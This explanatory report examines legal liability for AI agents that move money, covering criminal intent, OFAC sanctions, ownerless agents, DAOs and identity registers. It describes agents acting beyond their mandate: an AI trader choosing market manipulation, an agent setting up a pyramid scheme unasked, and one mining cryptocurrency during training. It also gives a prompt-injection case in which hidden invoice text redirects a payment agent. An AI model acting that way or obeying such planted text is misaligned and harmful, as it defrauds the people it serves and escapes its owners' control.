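The owner's guilt is less certain when an agent commits a larger crime than the one the owner ordered. Krook applies an English rule that made the owner guilty of the larger crime if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in 2016, in *R v Jogee*, and foresight now counts only as evidence of intent. If the owner in the running example ordered a theft and the agent also blackmailed the victim, a prosecutor might be able to prove only the theft.

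Proving who is responsible is usually the harder part. TRM Labs suggests that investigators ask who controlled the wallet's keys, who configured the agent and who received the money. The owner's instructions to the agent would be the best evidence, and Krook expects courts to order people under investigation to keep their chat logs. But if the owner runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no AI company has a copy of those instructions.

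Moving stolen money is usually a separate offence, money laundering, which generally requires knowing that the money came from a crime. The owner has that knowledge even if the software making the transfers does not.

### An agent that broke the law unasked

In 2010 Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, used a program to place deceptive orders that contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices. The program followed his instructions, so investigators could trace the crime to his decisions. Nerantzi and Sartor contrast this with an AI trader whose owner tells it only to make money, and which works out for itself that manipulating the market is profitable. They call it a "hard AI crime" when an AI agent intentionally does something criminal that no human intended or could reasonably have foreseen.

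Krook reaches a similar conclusion about the agent that set up a pyramid scheme unasked. Its user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the software has no legal personality. The people the agent hired are liable only if they knew about the scheme. Agents have already taken unrequested actions to make money. Krook cites an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training, although it was not told to and its task did not require it.

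A user who discovers the pyramid scheme and lets it continue can no longer claim ignorance, and spending the proceeds could be money laundering. It is harder to convict a user who never checks what the software is doing. Peterson and Nolette, in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, question whether existing American criminal law is adequate for such cases, because most offences require a guilty state of mind.

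Legal scholars have proposed several ways to hold the software's owner responsible. Krook would make users liable without proof of intent for risks that are common knowledge, and make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project proposes punishing people who delegate carelessly or fail to build a legal compliance mechanism into their agents.

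Nerantzi and Sartor object that punishing people who are not at fault conflicts with a basic principle of criminal law, which German lawyers hold to especially firmly. They also note that a society may accept some unpredictable harm in exchange for useful agents. But if owners were never held responsible for such harm, they could use an agent's independence as a shield.

An offence of careless delegation seems the most practical option for agents that handle money. These agents ordinarily have spending limits and lists of approved payees, so a prosecutor could show that an owner had switched them off. Punishing the software itself has less support. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* finds a coherent theoretical case for it, but concludes that modest changes to the laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would be better.

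An agent's owner can also be the victim. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* gives the example of a small British business that lets an agent pay invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use different bank details, and the agent uses them. British banks must refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but this customer did authorise the agent to pay invoices. Banks must also refund small businesses that a fraudster deceives into sending money, but here the fraudster deceived only the software.

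Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," a distinction that would help such customers. A business that approved payments to known suppliers has a better claim to a refund than one that let its agent choose whom to pay.

### Paying an Iranian wallet by mistake

US sanctions law avoids much of the difficulty over intent. Americans may not deal with people and organisations on the government's sanctions list, and OFAC can impose civil penalties without showing that the payer knew about the violation or intended it (strict liability). A foreigner can also break the rules by causing an American to do so.

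In 2026, Tether froze 344 million dollars in USDT at addresses linked to Iran's central bank, and OFAC then added two of those addresses to its sanctions list. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) considers what would follow if an American company's agent had sent money there while carrying out a routine payment. The paper was written by lawyers at the firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel, two of them former federal prosecutors.

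Enzer and colleagues expect the authorities to ask who controlled the payment, who knew about the risk and who benefited. The table applies these questions to an agent that pays a $2,000 invoice in a stablecoin.

| Party | What it might have known | What it gained | How it could have blocked the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the agent | Who the supplier was, if it checked | The goods or services | Spending limits, screening or human approval |
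| The wallet provider | Risk data about the address | Fees | By refusing to sign, if it controls signing |
| The stablecoin issuer | Whether the address was on the sanctions list | Interest on its reserves | By freezing the address |
| The operator of a payment program | Risk data, if it collected any | Fees | By refusing the payment, if it still controls the program |

The company that runs the agent is the most likely to be held responsible, especially if it funded the wallet and set the agent's limits. The operator of a payment program faces much less legal risk if nobody can change or control the code.

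Although liability is strict, OFAC does not fine every mistake. It considers the company's controls, whether the company cooperated, and whether it reported the payment itself. Criminal charges require a knowing or wilful violation, but courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A company could face prosecution if it knows its agent deals with poorly checked suppliers in high-risk countries and avoids screening so as not to find out more.

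Enzer and colleagues advise companies to screen addresses before the agent signs a payment and to make the agent pause for human review when something looks suspicious. American companies are liable for sanctions violations but have generally had no explicit duty to run a sanctions compliance programme. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the proposed Treasury rule for stablecoin issuers would be the first to impose that duty on a category of Americans.

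This system doesn't suit small automated payments. Each forbidden payment can count as a separate violation, so an agent that sent a hundred five-cent payments to a listed address could create a hundred violations with a total of five dollars. OFAC probably would not pursue the company over so little, but a cautious company still has a reason to refuse any agent it cannot identify. Strict liability therefore affects criminals mostly through honest companies, which have money and licences to lose.

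### An agent with no owner to be found

The software's owner may be hiding, or it may have no owner, and investigators will often be unable to tell which at first. Even an owner they can identify may be beyond reach. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that the person responsible for an agent may be dead, abroad or unable to pay.

Legal action is easier against the money than against the software. Most courts would still consider the 100,000 USDT in the running example the victim's property, and American prosecutors can sue to forfeit it without naming a thief. Sanctions are less suitable because the law behind most of them lets the U.S. president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and an agent without an owner may involve neither.

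Some people and companies that help the agent may still be liable. A hosting company that keeps the software running after learning what it does, or a broker who knowingly exchanges the agent's tokens for cash, can face charges in many countries. So could someone who added money to a stalled agent's wallet, knowing that it would resume stealing. A programmer who released general-purpose software years earlier would usually have committed no crime.

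### Why the duties fall on companies

Money laundering law requires banks, exchanges and similar companies to check customers and report suspicions, even when no one has been convicted of a crime. These companies have the duty because they handle many people's payments, have offices that inspectors can visit, and can lose their licences. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and the Anti-Money Laundering Challenge* (*Harvard National Security Journal*, 2026), Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon argue that these laws assume central control, an identifiable legal person and an intermediary based in some country.

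A transfer between two unhosted wallets has no such intermediary. If the operation in the running example paid into its hosting company's exchange account, the exchange would have to check where the money came from, but if the hosting company used its own unhosted wallet, no financial company would have to check or report the payment.

US sanctions law applies to every American, so a seller who accepts tokens from a sanctioned person breaks the law even if no company handles the payment. But to enforce the law, OFAC would have to find the payment and identify the seller, which is hard when neither wallet is linked to a name.

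Governments could close the gap by requiring everyone who accepts crypto to check the payer. But a shopkeeper has neither the tracing software nor the access to identity records to do this well, and people who pay one another in cash have no such duty.

### Organisations run by code

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) raise the same problem on a larger scale. A DAO is a group whose members vote with crypto-tokens and whose smart contracts carry out the decisions. According to Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon, about 50,000 DAOs existed in January 2025, and they control over 30 billion dollars. Courts have tried to fit them into existing legal categories, as the American judge did in the Ooki DAO case.

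Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon propose duties that grow with a DAO's size, activity and exposure to crime. A small club with little money would face light supervision, while a DAO that managed a large treasury or offered financial services would have to adopt identity checks. Anyone with the power to propose, approve or execute important payments could be liable, whether or not they held a formal office. DAOs could also pay into a common fund that compensates victims when their controls fail, in return for lighter treatment by regulators.

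They also suggest that a DAO's own code could raise an alarm, and even freeze transactions for a time, when a score passes a limit such as 0.7. Their example of a score is

0.5 × treasury ratio + 0.3 × volatility + 0.2 × holder churn

The treasury ratio is the DAO's assets divided by its debts, volatility measures swings in transaction fees, and holder churn is the weekly fall in the number of token holders. As written, the formula wrongly gives a DAO a higher score when it has more assets relative to its debts. A DAO with twice as many assets as debts would score 1.0 from the first term alone and set off the alarm. One with assets worth a tenth of its debts, volatility of 0.5 and churn of 0.2 would score only 0.24. Reversing the ratio would fix this, but the score would still measure financial trouble more than money laundering, and a successful launderer's finances may look healthy.

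Assigning responsibility by role is the more useful idea for AI agents. If an agent runs a DAO's treasury but five people can vote to replace it, those five are the obvious people to question. If no person can change or stop the code, this approach leaves nobody to hold responsible. Someone would also have to enforce the duties, and Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon acknowledge that it is unclear which international body should coordinate the system.

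### Tying each agent to a person

Several proposals would allow an agent to be traced to someone who can be held responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls this identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A seller might learn only that the agent is linked to a real person, while the police could obtain the name if they had legal grounds.

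Arbel and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal, a new kind of company called the "A-corp", which AI agents would run but identifiable people would own. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. Each action would need a digital certificate, which a bank or seller could check against a public register within a fraction of a second. The register could also record limits, so that a $20,000 payment would fail if the agent was authorized to spend only $10,000.

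Their proposal is meant to influence agents as well as owners. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, so the threat of losing the company's assets should make it more careful. Like fines, this threat is weak when the company has few assets. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a related proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, in which full registration would require a surety bond. The bond would pledge money in advance to cover claims, so a court would have something to collect.

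Criminals are unlikely to register their agents voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues agree that voluntary registration would fail, partly because some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would instead require agents that take significant economic actions to register, and require businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm, and unregistered agents would lose access to legitimate financial services.

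This would hinder the operation in the running example but might not end it. If only unregistered suppliers would serve it and they charged twice as much, its 100,000 dollars would last 25 months instead of 50.

A greater weakness is that a business has to recognise an agent before it can ask for a certificate. Arbel and colleagues would not impose new checks on people who act for themselves, so an unregistered agent could pose as a person. Businesses could prevent this only by checking the identity of every customer, which would bring back the costs and privacy problems of such checks. The register would work best at companies that already know their customers, such as banks and hosted wallet providers.

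A criminal could also register an agent in a money mule's name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system that verifies each person once, after which the person links each new agent separately. Sub-agents that share a parent agent's server connection inherit its link. Such a system hides the owner's name from the platforms the agent uses, but unless it limited the number of agents per person, a criminal could link many agents to one borrowed identity.

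The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says it is too early to tell whether identity systems for agents will work at scale. The obstacles it lists include tampering and the cost of connecting these systems to existing ones.
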